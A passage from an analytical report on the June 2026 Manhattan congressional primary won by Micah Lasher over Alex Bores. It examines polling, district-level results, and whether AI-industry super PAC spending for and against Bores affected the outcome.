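| 27 May–1 June | AARP (own poll) | 416, aged 50 and over | 21 | 32 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores, and ran its first advertisement in December. No public poll appears to predate either event. The earliest figure for Bores is the 9% in early February, after Think Big had run two advertisements against him, so his support before the attacks is unknown.

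The winter polls mostly measured name recognition. GQR's interviewers told people nothing about the candidates, and a Kennedy and a frequent critic of Trump came first and second. In Hart's March poll, 57% of voters didn't know Lasher or had no opinion of him, and 46% said the same of Bores. Among voters who knew all four leading candidates, Bores led Lasher 38% to 24%. That was encouraging for Bores, but people who know all four candidates by March follow politics closely, and the rest of the electorate might not vote as they do.

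Two polls from the last days of February also gave very different results, with Bores at 11% in GQR's and 20% in Public Policy Polling's. With samples of 500 and 608, a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. GQR telephoned people, while Public Policy Polling reached two-thirds of its sample by text message, so the two firms may have reached different kinds of voter. The difference between their results therefore doesn't show that Bores gained support.

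Comparing polls from the same firm is safer. Between GQR's two polls, Bores rose 15 points and Lasher 12, while Schlossberg fell 11. Between Hart's two, Bores rose 2 points and Lasher 6, while Schlossberg fell 5. Both firms found the contest narrowing to the two Assembly members, but they differed on which one was gaining faster.

Public Policy Polling and Hart each asked voters what they had heard about Bores, but not about his rivals. In Public Policy Polling's survey, 56% said it had been mostly negative and 9% mostly positive. Hart asked about communications in the previous few weeks, and 20% reported mostly negative information, 14% mostly positive, and 53% had seen or heard nothing. In both polls, more respondents liked Bores than disliked him.

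### A close race in May

Bores led three of the four May polls of likely voters by one to three points. The fourth, by Emerson, had Lasher ahead by two. Jewish Insider (2026) noted that Emerson's result differed from other recent public and internal polls.

None of these leads was large enough to identify the front-runner. Emerson's margin of error was 4.8 points, but that applies to one candidate's share. The gap between two candidates is less certain, because a voter who switches from one to the other changes it by two votes. For shares of 22% and 20% in a sample of 425, the margin on the gap is roughly

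1.96 × √((0.22 + 0.20 − 0.02²) / 425) ≈ 0.062,

or about six points. Emerson's result was therefore compatible with anything from a four-point lead for Bores to an eight-point lead for Lasher, before counting the 32% who were undecided.

PIX11 used the poll to choose who would take part in its debate and left out Schwalbe, who polled at 3%.

Emerson also found that men preferred Bores to Lasher by 27% to 19%, while women preferred Lasher by 24% to 15%. Public Policy Polling had found a similar gender gap in February. Results for small subgroups are uncertain, but two firms using different methods are less likely to make the same mistake. The gap favoured Lasher, since women made up 56% of Public Policy Polling's sample and 59% of Hart's in March.

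Lasher's 11-point lead in AARP's poll, released on 11 June according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12*, was too large to be explained by sampling error. But the poll excluded everyone under 50, and Bores may have been stronger among younger voters. In February he led Lasher by nine points among people aged 18 to 45 and trailed him by nine among those over 65.

About 62% of Hart's March sample was 50 or older. If Lasher led by 11 points in that group, Bores needed to lead by about 18 among younger voters to tie. If he led them by only nine, he would have trailed by about three points overall. This rough calculation combines polls from three months, so it can only suggest that Lasher was probably ahead by the start of June, and by less than AARP's headline figure.

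Emerson's poll appears to have been the last public poll of all likely voters, and the debates and most of the spending for and against Bores came after it. Fortune (2026) wrote three days after the primary that observers had expected Lasher to win, but the public polls gave little basis for confidence. In a vote on PIX11's website after its debate, 1,417 people gave Bores 40% and Lasher 38%, but they chose to take part, and nobody checked whether they could vote in the primary.

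### The issue voters called most important

AARP asked Democrats aged 50 and over which issue on a list was most important to their vote in the primary. Threats to democracy came first with 49%, followed by the cost of living with 9%, jobs and the economy with 8%, and Social Security and Medicare with 7%. Immigration and housing costs got 2% each.

AI was not on the list, so anyone who cared most about it had to pick something else, perhaps jobs, or decline to answer, as 3% of respondents did. The poll therefore can't show how many people were voting on AI. It does suggest that AI was of limited importance to older voters, because so many of them put threats to democracy first, though some might have chosen differently if AI had been listed.

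An issue can also matter a lot to voters without helping the candidate most associated with it. All the leading candidates promised to fight Trump, so voters worried about democracy could choose any of them. Conway, who campaigned almost entirely on fighting Trump, had 13% in the same poll.

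## 23 June 2026: how Lasher won

The Associated Press called the primary for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. (Campbell and Wuthmann, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, 2026). He led by about four percentage points that night, and the final count hardly changed the margin. The New York City Board of Elections certified his win over Bores in July, by 4,303 votes.

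| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |

The percentages are shares of all 107,890 votes cast, including the about 2% that did not go to any of these five candidates. If 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, Bores would have won by one vote.

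Schlossberg, who had led most of the winter polls, finished a distant third. Schwalbe came fourth despite missing most of the debates. City & State reported that she became better known only towards the end of the race. She finished ahead of Conway, who had raised $6.6 million by early June, or about $1,000 for every vote he received.

More than six in ten voters chose someone other than Lasher, but he needed only to come first. Ranked-choice voting might have produced a different winner. Schlossberg, Schwalbe and Conway received 26,126 votes between them. If all of those voters had also ranked Bores or Lasher, about 58% of them would have had to prefer Bores for him to overtake Lasher. If some had ranked neither, Bores would have needed a larger share of the rest.

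### The West Side and everywhere else

The 12th district contains all or part of eight State Assembly districts, and Bores won six of them. He lost the primary because his leads in those six were small and Lasher's leads in the other two were large.

| Assembly district | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 67th, on the West Side | Lasher | 3,495 |
| 69th, on the West Side (Lasher's own seat) | Lasher | 2,798 |
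| 73rd, on the East Side (Bores's own seat) | Bores | 392 |
| Five others combined | Bores in each | 1,598 |

Lasher's two districts gave him a lead of 6,293 votes. Bores's six reduced it by 1,990, which leaves the final margin of 4,303.

The 69th Assembly District covers the Upper West Side and Morningside Heights, according to West Side Rag's *Micah Lasher Wins UWS/Morningside Heights State Assembly Democratic Primary*. The congressional district ends at 110th Street, south of Morningside Heights, so some of Lasher's own constituents could not vote for him in this race. His lead over Bores in the rest of the 69th was still bigger than his lead across the whole district when he first won it in the June 2024 primary. He beat his nearest rival that year, Eli Northrup, by 2,456 votes, according to Columbia Spectator's *Micah Lasher Wins Primary for State Assembly District 69*.

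Bores had no comparable advantage in his own Assembly district, the 73rd. Even if he had won it by as much as Lasher won the 69th, he would have lost the primary by 1,897 votes. He also needed to do much better in the 67th, which neither man represented and where Lasher had his biggest lead.

Until 2022 the two sides of Central Park were in different congressional districts. Nadler represented the Upper West Side and Carolyn Maloney the Upper East Side. A new map then put both neighborhoods in one district, and Nadler beat Maloney in that year's primary. In 2026 Nadler supported Lasher and Maloney supported Bores. City & State described Lasher's victory as keeping the seat for the West Side.

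That description fits Lasher's vote better than Bores's. Outside the two West Side districts, across the Upper East Side, most of Midtown and nearby neighbourhoods, Bores led by an average of only about 330 votes per Assembly district. Lasher therefore had a regional base and ran almost level with Bores elsewhere. The margins are only a rough guide to each man's popularity, because they also depend on how many people voted and how much of each Assembly district is inside the 12th.

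### A high turnout

The Democratic primary in the 12th drew 47% more votes than the one in the neighbouring 13th district, in upper Manhattan and part of the Bronx, which was also close and held the same day. Akashic's *New York 13th Congressional District Democratic primary* (2026) lists 73,389 votes in the 13th, based on the certified results. Congressional districts in the same state have nearly equal populations, but part of the gap may reflect how many enrolled Democrats live in each.

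Adjusted roughly for population, turnout in the 2026 congressional primary was nearly 40% higher than in the 2024 Assembly primary in Lasher's district. The Columbia Spectator put turnout in the 2024 race at 13,373 and called it the district's most competitive since 2002. New York has 150 Assembly seats and 26 seats in Congress, so a congressional district has about as many residents as 5.8 Assembly districts. The 107,890 votes in the 2026 primary therefore equal about 18,600 per Assembly district.

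Turnout in 2026 was high for a local primary on the Upper West Side. A race for an open congressional seat normally attracts more voters than an Assembly race, so the higher turnout is not evidence that the AI-funded advertising brought people out. AI-funded groups spent $27 million on Bores, or about $250 for every vote cast in the primary.

### Two speeches

Bores conceded at a hotel on Lexington Avenue within minutes of the Associated Press calling the race. He congratulated Lasher, and when someone at the back began to boo, he laughed and stopped it. He called Lasher a dedicated public servant who would represent the district well, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026).

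He then turned to the money. "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," he said (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). In the fuller quotation, from an Associated Press story published by Fortune (2026), he blamed "a handful of oligarchs" who wanted no regulation of their industry and had decided to make an example of the race.

Bores had made AI regulation the centre of his campaign from early on. He overstated what his opponents wanted, since Leading the Future had endorsed the amended RAISE Act by June.

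"The example set here tonight was very much not the one they intended," Bores added, according to The Information.

Lasher spoke at Jacob's Pickles, a restaurant on the Upper West Side, with Nadler and Hochul beside him. Nadler called him "a worthy successor". Lasher said Nadler had taught him about leadership, including how to canvass voters outside Zabar's, a well-known local grocery.

He spoke briefly about AI. He told "the two big AI companies", which he said had taken an unusual interest in the seat, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". He listed three subjects on which he would ignore them: "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

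Lasher did not name the companies, but he presumably meant OpenAI and Anthropic. Like much of the press coverage, he treated the companies and the people connected to them as the same. He could claim independence from AI donors more easily than Bores could, though he owed a good deal to Bloomberg.

### What Lasher had done about AI

Rogelberg wrote that Lasher, after winning, "pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as the man he beat". But in the lines Rogelberg quotes from the speech, Lasher promised to make up his own mind and did not commit to Bores's plan or any particular bill. His record on AI, however, overlapped heavily with Bores's.

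Both men's names were on the RAISE Act, and Lasher had also worked on a draft of it. Lasher's other AI bills dealt with more ordinary uses of the technology. Dollars & Sense lists bills to study AI's effect on jobs in New York, limit banks' use of it in lending decisions, restrict employers' use of it in hiring, and protect health data, none of which the RAISE Act covers.

Bores voted against those four bills. He was often the only Democrat to oppose Lasher's legislation, according to Politico reporting cited in the same article. He usually objected that the bills were too broad. The votes partly support Lasher's claim that he alone had "voted consistently" for AI regulation. They also fit Bores's general approach of writing detailed rules for specific dangers. Someone who wants AI regulated can still think a particular bill would cover harmless software or be impossible to enforce.

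The article's author, who had hosted a fundraiser for Lasher, concluded that electing Bores would put "one more big tech booster in Congress". Bores's legislation makes that hard to believe. The New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* page for Bores lists a "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act", meant to stop automated decisions from discriminating against protected groups. He was therefore willing to regulate everyday uses of AI as well as frontier models.

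Bores was also still passing AI bills during the campaign. On 5 June, the day after the first televised debate, the Assembly approved his bill on chatbots that talk to children. The vote was unanimous, so Lasher cannot have opposed it. The bill would impose some of the country's strictest limits on chatbots that discuss mental health with minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Bores worked on it with State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, and City & State (2026) reported that it was one of several AI bills to pass both houses at the end of the session. Protecting children from AI was the first subject Lasher mentioned in his message to the companies, and he and Bores had no visible disagreement about it.

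In the debates, Lasher shifted the comparison to their careers. Goldiner's *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar over AI* quotes him telling Bores, "I chose public service. You chose Palantir." The contrast left out Lasher's own years in the technology business, at Sidewalk Labs. Both men had voting records on AI law, which are a better guide to their views on it than their former employers are.

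### Data centres and plans for Congress

Their AI platforms differed most clearly on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Lasher wanted a moratorium on building them, Axios reported after the vote in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores's federal plan focused on keeping data centres' electricity costs off household bills.

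Lasher's position had support in Albany. In the last week of its 2026 session, the legislature approved a one-year pause on new data centres in New York, reduced from a proposed three years. The bill also required data centres to buy renewable energy and allowed higher power prices for them than for other large businesses, according to *Big Tech takes a drubbing in Albany* (2026). The bill still needed Hochul's signature.

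A pause in New York would affect AI companies fairly little, because the industry had not yet built much there. The national moratorium that Lasher wanted would be far more serious for them, since developers need new data centres to train larger models and serve more users. A large developer could comply with a federal version of the RAISE Act and still expand. On data centres, then, Lasher had arguably taken the position more threatening to Leading the Future's donors, although the group left him alone. But a single new member of Congress had little chance of passing a national moratorium, while Bores had already got an AI safety law through a legislature.

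Bores and Lasher also gave AI very different amounts of attention. In April, the *Platform and Policies* page of Lasher's campaign had twelve sections, on subjects from resisting Trump and lowering the cost of living to foreign policy, and none was about AI. The climate section promised to support clean energy and hold large polluters accountable, but didn't mention data centres. The corruption section came closer to the dispute over AI money, with a promise to keep refusing donations from corporate political action committees. Elsewhere on the page, Lasher backed a federal bill to tighten the rules on "dark money".

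Bores had published an eight-part plan for AI alone and would probably have made AI his main subject in Congress. Lasher was likely to vote for many of the same rules, but he had given voters no reason to expect him to spend his first term writing them.

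## Whether the AI money helped or hurt Bores

By the end of primary week, commentators disagreed about whether Bores's four-point defeat was a win, a loss or a draw for the AI industry. City & State named OpenAI among the winners, although OpenAI says it gave nothing to any super PAC. NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The Information considered it a Pyrrhic victory, because the attacks had turned a local primary into national news and would probably make voters think more about AI in November. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* called the result a draw.

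People with a stake in the fight disagreed just as much. Brad Carson of Public First told Politico that the loss was "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby, according to text reposted in Encode AI's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. He also said that his network's pressure had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future, though OpenAI employees had been pressing for that too. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress thought the loss was embarrassing and said of Carson's account, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, since Lasher supported a moratorium on data centres.

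Leading the Future claimed little credit for the defeat, and its election-night statement did not mention Bores by name. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which supports regulation, told Axios that Leading the Future's leaders "know they were not responsible" for the loss. The group's silence is weak evidence of that. The winner had co-sponsored the law that Leading the Future had attacked Bores for, so the group had little to celebrate even if its advertisements had worked.

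Some of these verdicts conflict because they are based on comparisons with different hypothetical races. Whether Think Big's advertisements lost Bores votes depends on how he would have done without them but with the same news coverage and the same spending on his behalf. Whether Leading the Future should have left him alone depends on how he would have done without much of that coverage and spending either, since both were partly a response to the attack. The advertisements could therefore have lost him votes while the decision to target him gained him votes overall.

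### The backlash argument

*AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026), published by The Verge in May, gave the fullest version of the backlash argument. Bores had entered a field with a Kennedy, a Trump critic known from television and a candidate backed by the retiring congressman. By May he was level with Lasher, though his campaign did not buy its first advertisement until 11 May. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist who ran Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign, told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" until the AI groups attacked him. She considered the attention a gift because New York has the most expensive advertising market in the country.

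Bores's spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said the campaign had expected to work hard to get voters to care about AI regulation, but that Leading the Future started doing that work for it in December by drawing the attention of people who hadn't been thinking about the subject. NPR similarly reported in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026) that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. NPR disclosed in the same article that it receives money from Anthropic.

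Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores did finish that close, whatever the cause. No public poll appears to predate the attacks, so none supports the single-digit figure.

Polls from around the start of March don't clearly show how Bores was doing after three months of attacks. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports a poll from Leading the Future with Bores at 11% and one from Public First Action with him leading at 20%. These figures match the late-February polls by Schoen Cooperman and Public Policy Polling. A third poll, for George Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11%. All three came from groups or candidates with an interest in the race. If 11% was right, nearly $2 million of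 attacks had not yet produced much of a backlash. If 20% was right, Bores may have been rising, but Public First had no earlier poll from the same firm to compare it with.

Bores's support rose most clearly between early March and mid-May, when Leading the Future was spending very little. The first two rows below come from surveys by the polling firm GQR, and the last comes from the official count.

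| When | Total spent attacking Bores | Total spent supporting Bores | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million | 11% | 11% |
| Mid-May | $2.4 million | At least $2.5 million | 26% | 23% |
| Primary | $8.15 million | $19.26 million | 34.9% | 38.9% |

Between the two polls, attack spending grew by less than $0.5 million and friendly spending by at least $1.9 million. Most of that $1.9 million paid for Chris Larsen's advertisements, which had been on the air for only a week or two. Bores was also getting a lot of press at the time. Lasher gained almost as much as Bores without having been the target of an AI super PAC, so voters leaving Schlossberg for one of the two Assembly members may account for much of the rise. The polls don't show how much each cause contributed.

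Most of the attack money did not pay for advertisements about AI. The December spot about the RAISE Act cost about $120,000, or 1.5% of what Think Big eventually spent. The group's best-known later advertisements were about Palantir, ICE and Bores's donors. Someone who saw only those would have learned his name and a reason to dislike him. If the attacks made AI regulation his signature issue, they did so mostly through news stories about who was paying for them and through his allies' advertisements, at least one of which presented him as the target of an AI super PAC. His allies' spending therefore contributed to the backlash by publicizing the attacks.

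### The campaign's internal poll

Bores's campaign had one piece of evidence that seemed to connect the attacks to votes. In its internal polling, voters who had received negative information about him were more likely to support him, Nguyen reported. She did not report the sample size or the wording of the question, and campaigns choose which of their private polls to share. Even if the figures were accurate, they would not show that the attacks had helped him.

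People who follow politics closely are more likely to have heard attacks on a candidate, and they may also have liked Bores more to begin with. Suppose a pollster interviews 200 voters, half of whom follow politics closely, and suppose that the attacks change nobody's mind:

1. Among the 100 close followers, 70 have heard an attack. Bores has the support of 30%, whether or not they have heard one.
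2. Among the other 100, only 20 have heard an attack. Bores has the support of 10%, again whether or not they have heard one.
3. Of the 90 people who have heard an attack, 23 support Bores, which is 26%.
4. Of the 110 who have not, 17 support him, which is 15%.

The poll would show Bores doing ten points better among people who had heard the attacks, even though the attacks had no effect. Some evidence suggests this happened in Manhattan. In Hart Research's March poll, Bores led Lasher by 14 points among voters who knew all four leading candidates, and these voters were presumably paying the most attention.

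### Whether voters cared about AI

Piper argued the day before the vote that Leading the Future had copied the crypto industry's method without noticing why it worked. Like Bores, she thought voters paid attention to AI as they never had to crypto. Because Americans were "beginning to care intensely" about AI, she argued, an industry attack on a candidate over AI regulation could remind them of something they liked about the candidate. She said the plan had failed badly in less than a year.

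Her argument depends on how much AI influences people's votes, and national surveys only partly supported it. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th, Rogelberg reported. It had also risen further than any other issue, which fits Piper's view that voters will care more in future, though many still had other priorities in June 2026.

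The anecdotes from the district are mixed too. Two people who had canvassed for Bores described their experiences online. One said that about 90% of the people who stopped wanted to talk about AI in depth, while the other said that most of those who stopped for long had strong feelings about something else. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that The New Yorker informally interviewed residents the week before the vote and found them just as concerned about affordability, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party as about AI.

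### The argument that the attacks beat him

Bores lost by so little that even modestly effective attacks could have decided the race. He would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. That is about one in twenty of Lasher's voters, or 2.0% of everyone who voted. Without any of Lasher's voters, he would have needed 4,304 more votes from supporters of the other candidates or people who stayed at home.

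Think Big spent $8.15 million, or about $1,900 for each vote of Lasher's margin. Eric Neyman, a Bores supporter who was asking people to donate, made one of the few estimates of what a vote cost in this race. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, published in April, he guessed that $3,500 given to the campaign would produce about five votes, or $700 each. If Think Big's advertisements lost Bores even one vote for every $1,400 spent, half the rate Neyman guessed for donations, Bores would have won without them.

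That calculation shows only that the attacks could have been decisive. Neyman's figure was a guess, made while he was encouraging people to donate. It was also for donations to the campaign, which could fund voter outreach as well as television. Neyman thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances by bringing him favourable coverage. He put those chances at 20% in October and 30% in April.

He also warned in advance against reading too much into a close result. He wrote that people would draw a very different lesson from a one-point win than from a one-point loss, though neither would be much evidence of Leading the Future's strength. The same caution applies to a four-point loss. With a margin this small, anything that moved 2% of the voters was decisive, and several things besides advertising probably moved that many.

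### What experiments on advertising have found

Political scientists usually measure the effect of campaigning by choosing at random who receives it. Any other differences between people who see an advertisement and people who don't are then due to chance, which avoids the problem with the internal poll. No such experiment on the Manhattan primary has been published, so research from other elections can only suggest a plausible range for the effect.

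The best-known estimate of how much campaigning persuades voters applies to general elections, not to primaries like the one in the 12th district. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how people vote in a general election was zero. They argued that most voters in a general election follow their party. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, and Kalla and Broockman found more sign of persuasion there.

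Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested individual advertisements during the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on about 34,000 people, which they reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). Seeing one advertisement changed people's choice of candidate by about 0.7 percentage points on average. In the 12th district, that would be about 755 voters, roughly a third of the number needed to change the winner.

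The effect on Bores could have been larger. Nearly everyone in 2016 already had a view of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, but 46% of the voters in Hart's March poll did not know Bores or had no opinion of him. Manhattan voters also saw the advertisements many times. The effect could also have been smaller, because Bores's allies were answering the attacks with more money than Think Big had, while viewers in an experiment usually see an advertisement without an immediate reply.

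The timing of the advertising also matters. For *How Large and Long-lived Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomise when about $2 million of advertising started in different television markets and how heavily it ran, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The advertising strongly increased support for Perry, but most of the increase had disappeared about a week later. If Manhattan was similar, Think Big's winter advertisements had stopped influencing votes directly long before June. The money it spent in the last three weeks, nearly half the total, is much more likely to have mattered.

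Research on attack advertising partly fits both sides' accounts. Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner reviewed 111 studies in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (2007) and found no reliable evidence that attacks win votes for the side that makes them. They also found that people remembered attacks better and learned more about the campaign from them. Cass said roughly the same happened with Bores, although voters who learn about a candidate do not necessarily support him.

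In a race with more than two candidates, an attack can also help a candidate who had nothing to do with it. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (2023), Vincenzo Galasso, Tommaso Nannicini and Salvatore Nunnari ran a field experiment during an Italian mayoral race and found that one candidate's attack on another mainly benefited a third. Voters may punish a candidate for attacking a rival, but they could not vote against Think Big, because it was not on the ballot. Lasher could benefit from its advertisements without being responsible for them.

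### What the supporting money bought

Groups supporting Bores outspent Think Big by more than two to one, so if advertising works at all, their ads should have won him some votes. There is little sign of this in the late polls and the result. Bores averaged about 22% and Lasher 20% in the four May polls of likely voters, and by primary day Bores had gained 13 points and Lasher 19.

Bores's allies had an advantage of about $10 million in AI money over the last three weeks. Transformer had counted $5.5 million for him and $4.2 million against him by early June. After that, his supporters spent almost $14 million more and Think Big about $4 million more. This did not keep Bores level with Lasher, who did better among voters who decided late. But Lasher also had Bloomberg's money and much of the local party behind him, so the result does not show that Bores's advertisements failed. He might have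 lost by more without them.

One reason may be that the money came late and there was so much of it. Neyman originally estimated that $3,500 would bring Bores 12 votes. In April he cut this to five, mainly because Bores and outside groups had raised more than Neyman expected, and each extra advertisement does less once voters have seen earlier ones. At $700 a vote, $19.26 million would have bought about 27,500 votes, nearly three-quarters of Bores's total. That is hard to believe, so the later dollars must have bought far fewer votes than the early ones. Super PACs also get less airtime for their money than candidates do, because federal law entitles only candidates to a station's lowest rates shortly before an election.

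Many people had also voted before the last advertisements ran. Voters in the district cast 38,340 early ballots, according to figures from the local political writer Michael Lange quoted by Walsh (2026) in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*. That is about 36% of all votes in the Democratic primary. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $9 million in the last two weeks, and anything it spent after someone had voted could not change that person's vote.

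Candidates with heavy super PAC support had recently done poorly in the city. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) found that super PACs failed to elect their preferred candidates in eight major contests in the 2025 city primary, including the one for mayor, and succeeded in only four competitive City Council races. They spent $30 million on losing campaigns. These races are only loosely comparable to Bores's, because city candidates can get public matching funds and congressional candidates cannot. Donors may also spend the most on candidates who are already in trouble.

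A closer precedent is a 2022 Democratic congressional primary in Oregon, where a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate with ties to effective altruism. Flynn lost badly. A participant in a later discussion of the research, *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, concluded that money cannot "brute force" an election result. Bores did far better than Flynn, but he was a sitting legislator who had passed a law and had the support of several unions.

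### Whether friendly money tainted him

The supporting money might also have cost Bores votes by making him look like one AI company's candidate. His rivals clearly thought it could. At a forum in February, when Jobs and Democracy PAC had hardly begun spending, Lasher praised "Alex's very good bill on catastrophic risk", then told the audience that neither of the two major AI companies would set up a super PAC for his own campaign. In *The Race at the Center of Everything*, Lange, who moderated the forum, described the exchange as a blow to Bores.

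In response, Bores distinguished donations from individual AI workers, which the law caps, from unlimited super PAC money, and accused Lasher of repeating the message of Trump's donors. Lasher replied that he had condemned both super PACs, a position that was easier to explain briefly. Bores could not control his supporters' spending, and by June it had given Lasher, Schlossberg and Think Big much more to criticize. Think Big's "bought and sold" advertisement would have made little sense without the money spent to support him.

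Some of his allies saw the problem. Guardrails Alliance, a group made up mainly of unions and tech workers, joined the race in June to support Bores without what its co-founder Shaunna Thomas called "another set of billionaires". Nguyen asked on primary day whether corporate money might be a political liability even from the AI companies with the better reputation.

No public poll measured how many voters held the money against Bores. Lasher's use of the argument shows that he expected it to work. He had run campaigns since college and probably had some sense of the district's voters, but his expectation is weaker evidence than votes. Because Lasher had $10 million in support from Bloomberg, voters who objected to billionaires' money in general had little reason to move from Bores to him, and might have gone to Schwalbe or Schlossberg instead. The charge was a bigger threat to Bores among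 voters who wanted someone to stand up to AI companies, because that was his main promise.

### Explaining the result without AI

Many local writers thought AI had little to do with the outcome. Walsh, who lives on the Upper West Side and was pleased that Lasher won, objected to Politico's verdict that "Big Tech won the race" and credited local organising instead. The West Side has a dense network of Democratic clubs whose members know who votes. Lasher had the support of the clubs, the area's elected officials and Nadler. Nearly half of the early voters were over 65, and Bores had polled worse among older people.

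Lange had set out much of this before most of the AI money arrived. He wrote that the West Side "always beats the East Side" because it has more votes and its clubs and politicians usually back the same person. Our Town's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) also noted the West Side's recent record, but suggested the crowded field could complicate the pattern. Lasher had even won over two clubs on the East Side, where he sent thousands of households long policy briefings with letters from politicians they knew.

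Lange thought AI was Bores's best chance of overcoming this, because Bores knew more about it than Lasher did. But Lange wondered whether the district was the right place to campaign on it. Its residents are older and richer than most Americans, and many would be among the last to lose a job to AI. They worried more about Trump, which favoured a candidate who promised to carry on Nadler's work.

Erik Bottcher's withdrawal over the winter holidays may have mattered as much as any advertisement. Bottcher, a City Council member from the West Side, had raised more than $750,000 on his first day as a candidate, but he left the race to run for the State Senate. Nadler endorsed him for that seat, and Lasher became the only West Side elected official running for Congress. If Bottcher had stayed and taken just over a tenth of Lasher's eventual votes, and none from Bores, Bores would have won.

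The local explanation accounts well for Lasher's base of support but less well for how close the race was. Carolyn Maloney lost badly to Nadler in 2022, despite her decades in Congress. Bores had been in the Assembly for less than four years and came within four points of Nadler's chosen successor. Lasher was a weaker opponent than Nadler, but Bores was also a stronger candidate than his position would suggest. An obvious possible reason is the attention and money that followed Leading the Future's attack.

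### Dollars per vote

The spending looks very high per vote. AI-funded groups spent $27.41 million, or about $254 for each vote cast, and the $19.26 million spent for Bores came to about $512 for each of the 37,637 votes he won.

Neither figure measures the effect of the money. The first adds the spending for Bores to the spending against him, although the two were meant to cancel each other out. The second attributes every Bores vote to his allies' spending, including votes from people who had backed him since his first Assembly race. To calculate what each extra vote cost, one would need to know how many votes he would have won without that spending. The figures in the left-hand column below are invented.

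| Votes Bores would have won without the supporting money | Votes the money added | Cost of each added vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17,637 | About $1,100 |
| 30,000 | 7,637 | About $2,500 |
| 35,000 | 2,637 | About $7,300 |
| 40,000 | −2,363 | The money lost him votes |

The $512 average is the same in every row, even though the money works well in the first and does harm in the last. Similarly, Bloomberg's $10 million comes to about $238 for each of Lasher's votes, but the lower average does not show that Bloomberg's money was twice as effective.

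### How confident to be

Leading the Future almost certainly made Bores better known and better funded. Larsen and Public First both presented their spending as a response to the group. National news organisations rarely pay this much attention to a state legislator running for the House, and much of their coverage was about the group's attack on Bores.

Bores probably got a larger share of the vote than he would have in a race without any AI money or campaign against him. He started with less name recognition than Schlossberg or Conway and less establishment support than Lasher, yet he nearly won. Confidence in this conclusion should be moderate at best, because no public poll shows where he stood before November 2025, and he might have become Lasher's main rival anyway once Schlossberg faded.

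The effect of Think Big's advertisements on the people who saw them is much less certain. Advertising is most likely to work when conditions are like those in this race: it was a primary, many voters still didn't know Bores, and much of the money arrived just before the vote. Moving 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher would have been enough to decide the result. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The money spent supporting Bores probably won him more votes than it lost him, but each vote gained was very expensive, and the money's connection to AI may have offset some of the gain.

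Leading the Future could therefore have made Bores a serious contender and then narrowly stopped him from winning. A survey of the district from before November 2025, or an experiment that randomly withheld mailings from some households, could have helped separate the two effects, which the official vote count cannot do.

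## July to November 2026: how the two networks spent and fared

After Bores lost, Josh Vlasto told Axios that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national AI framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The network's main super PAC held $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Citation Needed's *Networks* put the combined cash of all three committees at $51.2 million on 9 July.

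Between then and early December, the network's independent expenditures rose from $24.7 million to $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. About $9.5 million of the increase supported Republicans and $3.4 million supported Democrats.

Public First was less active in federal races. Its super PACs had spent $20.8 million by 9 July and $23.3 million by 22 October, and nearly all of the increase went on Republican candidates. About $740,000 of it paid for attacks on Daniel Franzese in Florida's 25th district, where the network supported another Republican, Scott Singer.

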